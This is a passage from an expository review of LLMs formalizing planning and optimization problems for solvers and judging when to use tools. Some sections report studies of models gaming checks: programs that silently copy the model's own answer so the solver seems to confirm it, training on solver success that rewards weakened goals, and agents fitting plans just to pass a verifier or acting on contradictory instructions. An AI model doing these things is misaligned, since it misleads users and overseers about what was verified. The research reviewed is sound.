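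Missing constraints are also common. According to *Opt-Verifier* (2026), they make up 37.3 percent of errors on NL4Opt and 20.0 percent on Mamo ComplexLP, two collections of optimization problems in ordinary language. Existing systems usually start debugging only when the code crashes, and code with a missing constraint doesn't crash. *OptArgus* (2026) describes cases where the constraint appears in the model's written formulation but not in the code, which could fool even a careful reader. The treasurer could read "at most 10 volunteer hours" in the summary and still get A+D+E.

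All of these errors count towards $d$ in the delegation rule.

### One extra sentence

Planning benchmarks mostly describe standard problems that probably appeared in models' training data, while real requests come with odd conditions. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) added such conditions to Blocksworld and to CoinCollector, a game about finding a coin in a house. Annotators wrote 100 constraints averaging 16 words for each domain, and the researchers paired each constraint with one problem.

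The models included Gemini 3 Flash and several versions of DeepSeek and Qwen. They either planned directly or wrote a formal problem in one of four languages, and VAL checked the resulting plans against a correct version of the problem. The extra sentence often halved the success rate with either method. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model, lost about 30 percent. Direct planning did better overall than formalization, with and without the constraints.

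Even a short constraint can be hard to formalize. One of the constraints, for example, requires that whenever the red block moves, the yellow block must move next. In standard PDDL, whether an action is allowed depends only on the current state, and the state doesn't record which block moved last. The model has to add a fact, such as "yellow must move next", make it true when red moves, and block other moves until yellow has moved, which can affect every action in the domain. When the models' PDDL had no syntax errors, missing or badly defined facts of this kind were among the most common faults. The models did worse with PDDL3, a later version with built-in syntax for some constraints, than with ordinary PDDL because they made more syntax errors in it.

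Formalization also lost its usual advantages when the researchers added constraints. It had held up well on problems with renamed blocks, but with the constraints its scores on them fell by two thirds or more. Jiang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash could write faultless PDDL for 100 blocks, but their problems had no added constraints.

Both domains are simple games. The charity's limits are much easier to formalize, since each takes one line, but the result is more worrying for requests about order and timing, such as "don't hold the raffle until the accounts are finished".

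### Which language the model writes in

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, tested whether the choice of language matters. Their benchmark, CP-SynC-XL, has 100 combinatorial problems, such as scheduling bus drivers or choosing warehouse sites, with 4,577 instances of different sizes. For each problem, a model wrote one reusable program in each of three ways:

- plain Python, with the search written by the model
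- Python with OR-Tools, a library whose solver does the search
- MiniZinc, with the same OR-Tools solver behind it

The model had up to four rounds to fix programs that crashed or ran too slowly, and each program then had 256 seconds per instance. In the table, "correct" is the percentage of all instances solved correctly, and "passed" is the percentage of returned answers that a verifier accepted.

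| Model | Python: correct | Python: passed | OR-Tools: correct | OR-Tools: passed | MiniZinc: correct | MiniZinc: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 63.4 | 81.2 | 70.2 | 89.3 | 52.2 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 | 85.6 | 71.6 | 87.8 | 54.4 | 92.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29.1 | 60.9 | 43.9 | 83.9 | 30.0 | 88.8 |

Python with OR-Tools solved the most instances for every model, while MiniZinc had the highest pass rate among returned answers. Wang and colleagues think the models are more fluent in Python, while MiniZinc's stricter checks reject some faulty problems before the solver runs. MiniZinc's higher pass rate may also partly reflect which instances it answered. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it returned answers for 56.5 percent of instances, compared with 78.6 percent for OR-Tools, and the ones it missed were probably harder.

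Even the best of these programs gave the user a wrong answer fairly often. The researchers read the OR-Tools programs for the twelve problems with the most answers that broke the original rules, and found that all of these errors came from the translation. In 38 percent of the cases, the model had silently dropped one or two constraints from a long description. In 16 percent, it had replaced the rules in the request with the usual rules of a familiar problem. In another 10 percent, it had misread special values in the data, such as a zero that it took to mean "no road". The remaining 36 percent came from confusion over how to present the answer. Some of those may be faults of the test format, so the table probably slightly understates how well the models translated.

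### Asking for a faster program

A second prompt also asked for efficiency and suggested standard techniques such as tighter bounds. The programs hardly got faster. In plain Python and OR-Tools, 40 to 63 percent of the instances that both versions solved took longer than before. For the two stronger models, accuracy changed by at most 3.6 percentage points. With OR-Tools, DeepSeek-V3.2's share of correct instances fell from 43.9 to 36.5 percent, and the share of its answers that passed fell from 83.9 to 67.8 percent.

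The loss came from shortcuts the model hadn't proved safe. For the charity, a model might reason that A draws the most people per pound and add the line `constraint A = 1;` to narrow the search. The solver would return a plan with 125 attendees and mark it as optimal, even though the extra line had excluded the best plan. A verifier that checked money and hours would also accept the plan because it stays within both limits.

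About 13.5 percent of the OR-Tools programs written for speed contained an unproved bound. GPT-5.3-Codex's bounds were usually correct, and its programs with such bounds scored 2.8 points higher on average than the ordinary versions, while DeepSeek's programs with such bounds scored 6.7 points lower. In plain Python, 16.2 percent of the programs replaced a complete search with one that could miss solutions. A model that writes a solver's input should therefore stick to the request, and someone should test any speed-up separately. Szeider's method does this by running the original problem alongside the faster version.

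### When the program repeats the model's own answer

Even a program that looks faithful to the problem may leave the solver nothing to do. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examines the reasoning that models write before they produce a program. The results reported in November 2026 cover 2,000 attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B at scheduling meetings, solving logic grids and stacking blocks. The study excludes models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose developers show only summaries of the reasoning.

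The models were instructed to leave the solving to the program, but in 85 percent of the reasoning traces they worked on the answer anyway. This took up 24 percent of the reasoning tokens. Usually it only wasted them, because the program then worked out the answer from scratch.

Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9 percent) used something from the model's own answer. In the most extreme cases, 47 programs copied the answer directly. For the charity, such a program would just print "B, C, D". Another 88 fixed part of the answer in advance, and 28 arranged the search to reach the model's answer first. Of the 47 direct copies, 40 came from GPT-OSS-120B on one meeting-planning task in Python.

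When the model's own answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that copied it gave a correct result, compared with 32 percent of the 84 programs that searched independently. When the answer was right, no test of the output could detect the copying. A developer could therefore see good scores and believe that a solver had confirmed every plan, although the model had produced some of them unaided.

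Warnings in the prompt reduced the behavior by only about a quarter. It worked much better to replace names, times and durations with placeholders and supply the real values only when the program ran. In the charity's case, the model would see `BUDGET` and `COST_A` instead of 1,000 and 400, so it couldn't tell which events fit. The number of tokens used for solving fell by 97 percent. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, though that gain could be due to chance. Qwen wrote 54 percent more reasoning per problem, while GPT-OSS wrote 31 percent less.

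This is easy to adopt where the numbers are easy to separate from the rest of the request, as in the charity's table of events. But the test covered only two models and two scheduling tasks, and a model can still omit the constraint that uses `HOURS` even when its value is hidden.

### Rewarding a model when the solver succeeds

Training a model to translate problems by rewarding it whenever the solver finds a plan is convenient because the result is available immediately, but it can reward the model for changing the problem. If the trustees ask for 135 attendees, a faithful translation comes back "unsatisfiable" and gets no reward, while a translation that lowers the target to 130 gets a plan and a reward.

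In August 2026, Zhang, Mao and colleagues measured this effect on four PlanBench domains in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*. They counted a translation as faithful only if the solver found a plan and the formal problem agreed with a reference version.

| Method | Solver found a plan (%) | Faithful as well (%) | Unfaithful share of solved problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM+P, no training | 35.5 | 28.3 | 20.4 |
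| Trained on solver success alone | 39.8 | 25.6 | 35.7 |
| Trained in three roles | 70.8 | 66.3 | 6.4 |

Training on solver success alone made the solver succeed more often but made the translations less faithful. The most common fault in the translations was a weakened goal. The first row used GPT-4o, while the paper's own method used the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The change of model probably doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen without training scored about the same as GPT-4o in a separate comparison.

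In the third method, one model learns to write the problem, predict whether the solver will succeed, and repair failures using the solver's error messages. The prediction, which also forms part of the reward, averaged 0.76 for faithful problems and 0.48 for solved but unfaithful ones, even though training used no faithfulness labels. The paper's bound on the predictor's error includes the rate at which solver success and correctness disagree, so the bound offers little protection if the model finds new ways to increase that rate. A developer using this method would still need to compare some of the translations with the original requests.

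### Parts that pass separately and fail together

Each part of a formal problem can also match what the user asked for while the whole does not. Suppose one committee plans the charity's events and another plans its publicity, and each has a verifier that checks only that committee's costs against the same 1,000-pound budget. The first committee chooses B+C+D for 1,000 pounds and the second orders posters for 150 pounds. Both verifiers accept because neither counts the other committee's costs, so the charity overspends by 150 pounds.

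Dividing the money in advance avoids this but can be wasteful. If the charity sets aside 150 pounds for posters, the best events plan draws 110 people. If the posters then cost only 100 pounds, the charity could have drawn 125 people by spending the other 50 pounds on events.

Dev, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose*, studied this problem in November 2026 with three travel programs that plan the itinerary, the bookings and the packing. Each program obeys its own limits, but the first two spend the same money. Prices are uncertain, so a plan counts as within budget $B$ if its total cost has at least a 90 percent chance of staying there:

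$$\Pr\Big(\sum_k c_k \le B\Big) \ge 0.9$$

Here $c_k$ is the amount that program $k$ spends. For 20.7 percent of the budgeted requests that had a feasible plan, running the programs one after another broke a shared limit.

The probability constraint must apply to the total price rather than to each price separately. Adding up cautious estimates of each price never broke the limit, but it produced plans for only 30 percent of requests. Estimating the total directly produced plans for 60 percent. Treating the prices as independent was far too optimistic, because flights and hotels tend to get expensive at the same time, and 92 percent of the resulting plans failed a later check.

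The researchers also let Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon coordinate the same programs on 260 requests. Between 15 and 30 percent of their plans broke the money rule, even in versions where a verifier checked each plan and sent failures back. The verifier tested plans on the same 2,000 simulated sets of prices that the agents had used to plan. An agent that adjusted a plan until it just passed had partly fitted it to those prices, so the plan could fail on new ones. Most violations were tiny, with a 10.3 percent risk of overspending instead of the permitted 10.

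Checking the agents' plans against fresh prices removed the overruns but left only 32 to 41 percent of the feasible requests with a valid plan. The agents could not revise rejected plans, so a fairer test might give a higher figure. The researchers' own coordinator estimates the total first and plans the programs together only when the shared money is at risk. Its final check also uses fresh prices. It found a plan whenever an exhaustive search did, and a separate simulation rejected none of its plans.

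That simulation used the same assumptions about prices. When the researchers made prices vary 25 percent more than assumed, only 0.7 percent of the coordinator's plans stayed within the limit, so wrong numbers in a formal problem can do as much damage as a missing line.

### Checks on the translation

The simplest protection is a verifier that someone writes from the user's request without looking at the model's translation. For the charity, checking three sums would be enough to rule out A+D+E, but it wouldn't reveal an extra constraint like the one that forced A into the plan.

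*Beyond Objective Equivalence* proposes testing the formal problem itself with plans already known to be valid or invalid. The charity could test A+D+E, which breaks only the limit on hours. If the formal problem accepts that plan, the limit is missing. The charity could also test B+C+D, which is valid. If the formal problem rejects it, there is an unwanted constraint. This catches both kinds of error if someone can supply the test plans. A treasurer with last year's records might be able to, but a person with a one-off request often can't.

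*VeriSimpl* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar et al., 2026) uses the solver to generate test cases. For each constraint, the solver looks for one plan strictly inside the limit, one exactly on it and one that breaks it. A language model then reads the original request and judges whether each plan is allowed. If the charity's translation lacks the limit on hours, the best plan strictly under 1,000 pounds is A+D+E. The model has to check only that plan against the email, and it should notice that the plan takes 11 hours. The method improved accuracy on four benchmarks. Its weakness is that a model both writes the translation and judges the cases, so if it misreads "10 hours" as 10 hours per event, it will repeat the mistake when judging.

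Another approach is to change a number and see whether the result reacts sensibly. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) criticizes an earlier test that flagged a translation whenever an extreme change moved the result by less than 5 percent. Doubling the charity's volunteer hours wouldn't raise its best attendance, so a correct translation could fail that test, and a false alarm can prompt a repair that damages the translation. Setting the hours to zero is a better test, since a correct translation must then return no events.

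Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*. GPT-4.1-mini wrote PDDL problems and could repair them up to twice, using error messages from a planner, VAL and other checks, plus comments from a second model call acting as a critic. On 60 problems from three delivery and satellite domains, the share that passed all the checks rose from 40.0 to 41.7 percent, while the share that matched the reference problem fell from 66.7 to 56.7 percent. On problems with numbers and durations, which are closer to the charity's, 73.3 percent passed the checks (when the prompt included an example), but only 6.7 percent matched the reference.

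A mismatch doesn't prove that a translation is wrong, because the same request can have several correct translations. The critic's results are a clearer warning than the mismatches, since it agreed with the researchers on only 13 of the 24 translations they judged by hand, little better than chance. Repair works well for syntax errors, which a program can detect, but these results give little reason to trust it for errors of meaning.

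### Asking the user

Sometimes the request is incomplete, and no check against its text can supply the missing fact. If the trustees write only that "volunteers are limited", a model may assume 12 hours without saying so.

Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández (2026), in *SAILOR*, built a system that asks the user about any number that appears in the program but not in the request. They removed important numbers from 1,723 optimization problems and had GPT-5.3-Codex translate the problems into programs. On NL4LP, a set of fairly simple problems, the share of programs that gave the right optimal value rose from 16.3 percent without questions to 87.6 percent with an average of 1.4 questions. On the hardest set, ComplexLP, it rose from 5.7 to 27.0 percent with an average of 5.7 questions.

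The user was a program that always knew the exact answer, so real users would probably get smaller gains. The researchers also chose which numbers to remove using much the same measures of importance that the system uses to choose its questions. Asking questions also can't correct a poor translation. On ComplexLP, the system found the right value only 46.0 percent of the time even with the complete description, and replacing GPT-5.3-Codex with the weaker GPT-4o-mini halved the score on NL4LP.

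If the model leaves out the limit on hours, the program contains no suspicious number to ask about. *Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap with a system that looks for missing goals, constraints and business rules before it writes code, then decides whether to ask another question or start. For a small charity, the simplest version may be to generate a plain-language list of the limits from the finished code and ask the user, "Is anything missing?"

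### Measuring translation errors directly

An experiment could measure how much of $d$ comes from translation. Two specialists would separately formalize several hundred real requests. If they disagree about what the user meant, the request is ambiguous, and the right response is to ask the user. For each remaining request, the researchers would write one test plan per constraint that breaks only that constraint, plus several valid plans, including the best one. They would then check these plans against the newest models' translations and count the missing, added and altered constraints.

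The same models should also plan each request unaided, because some misreadings would spoil the plan with or without a solver. A model that takes "10 hours" to mean 10 hours per event, for example, will get the charity's plan wrong either way. Amonkar and colleagues found a hint of this overlap. Of the 84 independent programs written after a wrong answer in the reasoning, 37 reached the same wrong answer by their own search. If most translation errors also occur in unaided planning, they are a reason to ask the user more questions whether or not the model uses a solver. If most appear only in the formal version, they count against using a solver, and a model that plans well unaided might do better with just a verifier.

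## Can models tell when they need help?

Whether a model should decide for each request whether to use a solver or verifier depends on how well it can estimate the chance that its own plan is wrong. Most of the evidence on this comes from arithmetic and factual questions, so the answer also depends on how much of that evidence applies to plans.

### Measuring need for a particular model

A small model may need a calculator for a sum that a larger model gets right every time, so whether a tool is necessary depends on the model as well as the question. Cheng, Fan and colleagues at the University of Maryland measured this separately for each model in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (May 2026). They asked a model the same question ten times without tools and counted the tool as necessary if any answer was wrong.

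Suppose the model errs with probability $u$ on each run and the runs are independent. The chance that $N$ runs mark the tool as necessary is then

$$1 - (1 - u)^N$$

For a request with $u = 0.10$, ten runs give that result 65 percent of the time. That result is wrong if the charity only wants a rough draft, for which the threshold was 0.23. If the hall deposit is at stake and the threshold is 0.035, the opposite result is wrong, and it occurs the other 35 percent of the time. The number of runs therefore acts as a hidden threshold. When Cheng and colleagues used fifteen runs instead of five, the share of arithmetic problems counted as needing a calculator rose from 26.2 to 34.7 percent.

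The study tested four small models on 4,000 problems, ranging from 21 + 59 to chains of up to 39 numbers. It then offered each model a calculator and recorded whether the model used it. The first two columns below are calculated from the study's counts.

| Model | Used calculator when needed (%) | Used calculator when not needed (%) | Decisions at odds with need (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76 | 45 | 41.7 |
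| Qwen3-4B | 30 | 15 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26 | 14 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25 | 31 | 54.0 |

Of the four models, Qwen3-8B mostly overused the calculator, while the other three underused it. Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator less often when it needed help than when it didn't. For every model except Llama-3.1-8B, never using the calculator would have matched need more often than the model's own decisions did.

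The last column counts unnecessary calls and missed calls equally, so it is a poor guide to which model is safer. Qwen3-8B missed a needed call on 3.5 percent of all problems, compared with 14.5 percent for Qwen3-4B. With a deposit at stake, the charity would prefer Qwen3-8B even though its total in that column is higher.

The models' tool use also changed with the subject. On 817 factual questions, with a search tool instead of a calculator, Qwen3-8B skipped needed searches more often than it ran unnecessary ones, while Qwen3-4B did the reverse. A designer therefore can't fix the problem by making a model call tools more or less often across the board.

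### Telling models to use fewer tools

When2Tool, the benchmark in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (also May 2026), has 18 environments covering calculation, factual recall and following a procedure step by step. Each has easy, medium and hard tasks. The six models tested were from the Qwen3 and Llama families and had 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Without tools, they solved on average 69 percent of the easy tasks and 16 percent of the hard ones.

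With tools available and no advice on using them, the models called them far too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models to use tools only if necessary made almost no difference. Telling them that tools were expensive had a larger effect, but not the intended one:

| Tasks | Change in calls per task | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.55 | −6.3 |
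| Medium | −0.47 | −7.9 |
| Hard | −0.35 | −11.1 |

On average, the warning removed useful calls along with useless ones, and each call removed from a hard task lowered accuracy almost three times as much as one removed from an easy task. Both Llama models, however, became slightly more accurate overall.

Asking the models to consider whether they needed a tool before acting helped some Qwen models on easy tasks, but it badly hurt the Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 percent because it wrote that it would call a tool but then didn't write a valid call.

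### Estimating need from a model's internal states

As a model processes a request, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called hidden states. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state at the end of the request, before the model has written anything. The weights $w$ and the offset $b$ come from training on labelled examples, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability that the model needs a tool. Training the probe doesn't change the model.

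When2Tool trained a probe for each of six models on 900 tasks and tested it on 2,250 others. It scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen task that needs a tool gets a higher $p$ than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The probes scored between 0.89 and 0.96.

The researchers then used the probe to choose the first sentence of the model's answer. If $p$ is below a chosen threshold, the answer begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins by stating that the model needs a tool. The model writes the rest and can still reverse this decision. This method, Probe&Prefill, cut tool calls by 38 percent on average and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

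The average combines very different results. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points, while Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2. A developer would need to test the method on their own model before relying on it.

The adjustable threshold is useful, though. On Qwen3-4B, a threshold of 0.1 gave 91.1 percent accuracy with 0.99 calls per task, and a threshold of 0.5 gave 88.5 percent with 0.58 calls. If a call costs 1 pound, 0.1 is the cheapest of the five thresholds tested when an error costs 200 pounds, and 0.5 is the cheapest when an error costs 5 pounds.

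Cheng and colleagues used their own probes more forcefully, to start or block the model's tool calls. On new arithmetic problems, this reduced the share of decisions that didn't match the model's need for the tool from 41.6 to 9.4 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8 to 14.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The improvement for Qwen3-8B is smaller than it looks, since never calling the calculator would have reduced its figure to about 14 percent.

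### Does the model know, or is the problem just visibly hard?

A good probe score doesn't establish the claim in the When2Tool paper's title that models already know when to call tools. A probe could distinguish a trillion-scale multiplication from 12 + 7 by the size of the numbers, which would predict failure well even if the model had no estimate of its own ability.

The researchers checked this by training a second probe solely to separate easy tasks from hard ones. On Qwen3-4B, with both probes at a threshold of 0.7, the need probe gave 84.8 percent accuracy with 0.46 calls per task, and the difficulty probe gave 82.2 percent with 0.47. The difference is small, and the need probe also had more training examples. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison doesn't rule out surface cues.

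Other studies also suggest that a problem's general difficulty is easier to detect than a particular model's chance of solving it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that probes' estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with how difficult people found the problems, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's success rate. The correlation with success rate fell as GPT-OSS reasoned more before answering. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) describes a similar gap between human ratings and difficulty scores based on language models' attempts.

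Probes can also succeed by detecting something unrelated to the question being studied. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe identified three kinds of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy, but only because the tasks for each kind had a different format.

A related doubt is whether a probe reads an answer the model has already computed or computes the answer itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could identify the first digit of the correct sum even when the model went on to give a wrong answer. The probes were accurate only in the model's deeper layers, which is some evidence that they hadn't simply learned to add, but the paper doesn't treat it as proved that the model had worked out the sum internally.

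The two tool studies seem to disagree about how well probes work outside arithmetic. The When2Tool probes did well across all its subjects, whereas Cheng and colleagues found a much weaker signal on factual questions. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. When2Tool's hard factual tasks ask about invented events and ciphers, which are easy to tell apart from simple questions such as when the Moon landing happened. When2Tool also applied its Qwen3-4B probe to six ordinary question sets without retraining it, and the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80. Training on the new questions didn't consistently restore it.

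There is some evidence for a signal that goes beyond surface cues. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions. The probes also predicted whether models would answer other kinds of factual questions correctly, and did so better than the models' own stated confidence. They did worse on mathematical reasoning, so a probe trained on one kind of task may be of little use on another.

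### Is the fault in recognizing the need or in acting on it?

Cheng and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether the model would call the tool. By comparing the two probes, they traced each wrong decision to one of two stages. In most errors, the first probe had correctly predicted whether the model needed the tool, but the model did the opposite. They call this a "knowing-doing gap".

That conclusion follows almost automatically because the probe is more accurate than the model's decisions. On Qwen3-8B, decisions that followed the probe were wrong 9.4 percent of the time and the model's own decisions were wrong 41.6 percent of the time, so at least three quarters of the model's errors must be on problems the probe got right. An equally accurate program that counted digits would support the same conclusion, but its count would not be evidence of what the model knew.

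The evidence about the second stage is stronger. The researchers shifted the hidden states of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B along the direction linked to calling a tool, which reversed at least 94.5 percent of the wrong decisions on arithmetic. This shows that the direction affects what the models do. The researchers had no comparable test for the direction linked to need.

Asking the models directly gave worse results than the probes. Llama-3.1-8B answered that it needed no tool for any of the 817 factual questions, although it had failed at least once on 28 percent of them. Asking the question also changed Qwen3-8B's later decision on 49 percent of the arithmetic problems. A developer who asks a model whether it needs help may therefore be misled about how it behaves when nobody asks.

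### Larger models

*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, June 2026) compared the tools 18 models said they would need with the tools they used. For each of 1,076 tasks, a model first listed the tools it would need, without starting the work. In a separate attempt, it could use any tools it chose. The table shows average scores, where 100 means the model named or used exactly the right tools.

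| Model | Tools needed: named | Tools needed: used | No tools needed: named | No tools needed: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 94 | 68 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | 97 | 81 | 94 | 59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98 | 86 | 37 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 98 | 96 | 45 | 14 |

On tasks that needed no tools, GPT-5.5 recognized this 68 percent of the time but refrained from using tools only 33 percent of the time. The high scores in the first column are less meaningful than they appear, since a model that listed tools for every task would also score well there.

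The study can't show whether the models misjudged their own abilities, because it used the same labels for every model. The results also give little reason to worry about the extra calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used unneeded tools in most of the no-tool tasks and passed 96 percent of them, while GPT-5 used such tools much less often and passed 61 percent. Some of the tools the researchers considered unnecessary may have helped.

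Underuse is more dangerous for the charity, and so is carrying on with a request that makes no sense. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether agents carry on when they shouldn't, using 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. An agent should carry out one version and refuse or ask a question about the other. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 percent, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4 percent.

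One of the eight categories, conflicting constraints, resembles the trustees' request for 135 attendees. The models completed the workable version 90 percent of the time but stopped at the contradictory one only 41 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 handled both versions correctly in 69 percent of these pairs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 41 percent. These two per-model figures are rough because each category has fewer than 40 pairs and each model tried each task once.

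Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. An agent working for the charity could pay the 200-pound deposit and only then find that no plan fits the budget. In the categories where the problem became apparent during the work, the agent had seen the evidence and continued anyway in 74 percent of the failures.

Models that completed the workable version of a pair were, if anything, slightly less likely to stop at the unworkable one. Newer GPT-5 models were generally better at acting and worse at stopping than earlier ones, while newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping.

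### Checks that agents leave unused

An agent that doubts its work still has to use the verifier. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 31 mathematics problems. A hidden program replaced one tool result with a plausible wrong one. In one setup, the agent could ask a fresh copy of the model to review a result. In another, it could call a verifier that used a different mathematical method. In a third, the software made the agent reconsider its answer before submitting it.

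| Setup | Used the verifier | Checked in any way | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional fresh review | 7 of 54 | 37 of 54 | 43 of 54 |
| Optional verifier | 19 of 55 | 41 of 55 | 45 of 55 |
| Compulsory reconsideration | none available | 50 of 55 | 55 of 55 |

The agents often noticed the error without the verifier, for example by repeating the calculation. In the two setups where the verifier was optional, they were right in only 12 of 31 trials when they made no check of any kind. They were right in 25 of the 26 trials where they called the verifier, although they may have called it mainly when the error was obvious.

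Compulsory reconsideration probably did so well partly because the problems were easy. The hidden program also altered only one result, so an agent that repeated the call got the true value. A verifier with a permanent fault would be harder to catch. But the agents made little use of the optional verifiers, which fits the results of the satellite-planning tests and is another reason for the software to automatically run checks that take little compute.

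### Forecasts of success

Most users can't probe the internals of GPT-5.5 or Claude, but they can ask the model how likely it is to succeed at a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models this before each of 1,140 coding tasks. Every Llama, GPT and Claude model they tested was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could do from tasks they couldn't. Newer models were generally no better at this, though the Claude models did improve.

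In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline each of nine coding contracts in turn. Each success earned a dollar and each failure cost one. The researchers chose tasks so that a model could do about half of them, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began accepting only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and roughly broke even.

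The models made close to the best choices given their own forecasts of success, but those forecasts were too high. This places the fault in the models' judgement, whereas Cheng and colleagues place it in the step from judgement to action. Both results can hold if the hidden states contain information that the models don't use in their stated forecasts. We can't say which fault matters more until someone tests for both on the same tasks.

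A later study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), also found that models were overconfident on average across a range of tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues describe agents that predicted a 77 percent success rate but succeeded 22 percent of the time. The agents' forecasts before starting a task tended to separate successes from failures better than their reviews afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. Asking the agents to look for bugs gave the most realistic estimates.

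Models don't reliably get better at judging their chances of success by watching their own progress, either. When Barkan and colleagues asked for a new forecast after every tool call on longer coding tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on.

A constant bias is easy to correct. If every forecast is 55 points too high, the charity can subtract 55. Poor ranking is a bigger problem. If risky and safe requests get the same forecast, the charity can't use the forecasts to decide which requests to delegate, however it adjusts them.

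### From sums to plans

These studies are good evidence that models often make poor decisions about tools, but much weaker evidence that a model or a probe could identify the planning requests that need a solver.

In arithmetic, longer expressions with larger numbers are usually harder, so the difficulty is visible before starting. The difficulty of a plan depends more on how its limits interact. With the charity's budget and hours, three plans draw at least 125 people, one draws at least 130 and none draws 135. Emails asking for 125, 130 and 135 people would differ only in that number. A probe that responds to length or number size would give them nearly the same score, although the attendees-per-pound method solves only the request for 125.

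When2Tool's scheduling tasks come closest to planning. The hard ones require finding a free hour among 15 or more meetings. But a model can check each possible slot against one meeting at a time, which doesn't work for the charity's events. The benchmark's longer tasks chain three steps but involve no competing choices.

The strongest models may reason at length before they give a plan, so their success depends on work they haven't done when the probe makes its prediction. The falling correlations for GPT-OSS suggest that this makes prediction harder. The two tool studies used models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the forecasting studies used coding, quiz and similar tasks, so it is still unclear how well a frontier model can predict its own planning errors.

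The charity can partly avoid that question by checking every plan and calling a solver only when a plan fails. Forecasts matter more when checking takes a lot of time or computation, when no program can test the constraint, or when the charity needs the best plan and not just a valid one.

### Separating self-knowledge from difficulty

Researchers could also test self-knowledge with paired requests that differ in only one number, this time with a valid plan for both, like the charity's targets of 125 and 130. They would have a model plan each request 20 times without tools, check every plan with a verifier, and keep the pairs in which the model nearly always succeeds on one request and often fails on the other. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues already have tasks in ordinary language with a hidden formal version for checking. Corrêa and colleagues' larger tasks would be better for frontier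 models, but someone would first have to rewrite them as ordinary requests.

The model would forecast its success on each request before planning. *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of command-line tasks, offers a sensible procedure for this. It averages five forecasts per task and compares the average with the model's own success rate over repeated attempts. In separate runs, the model would have a solver and could choose whether to call it. For open models, researchers would also train a probe on other kinds of plans.

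Guessing would identify the riskier request in half the pairs. With 400 pairs, a score above about 55 percent would be hard to attribute to chance. Because the requests in a pair look alike, a good score could not come from obvious signs of difficulty. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) raises a similar concern about scores that pool all tasks, since these mix real foresight with differences in difficulty and in how far the agent has progressed.

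If the forecasts or the probe identified the riskier request but the model called the solver equally often for both, there would be a gap between recognizing a risk and acting on it in planning too. If neither did better than guessing, the charity would be better off with a fixed rule. The researchers should also test each model's probe on the other models' failures. If it predicted those as well as its own model's failures, it would be measuring how hard the request is for models in general, and a single difficulty estimator could work for all of them.

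## Can training make models delegate when they should?

A designer can write software that calls a solver for every request of a certain type, but a fixed rule can't separate the charity's easy requests from its hard ones, as a model might learn to do. Unlike the probes in the last section, which left the models unchanged, training changes the model that decides whether to delegate.

### Why prompts weren't enough

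*Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2024) compared seven ways of getting models to write code when it would help. The methods included plain instructions, a prompt from the agent framework AutoGen, and OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which lets a model run programs while it answers. For each of the six models tested, no method was best on all 14 tasks. The table shows the percentage of problems GPT-4o solved on four of the tasks, including BoxLift, which is about robots lifting boxes.

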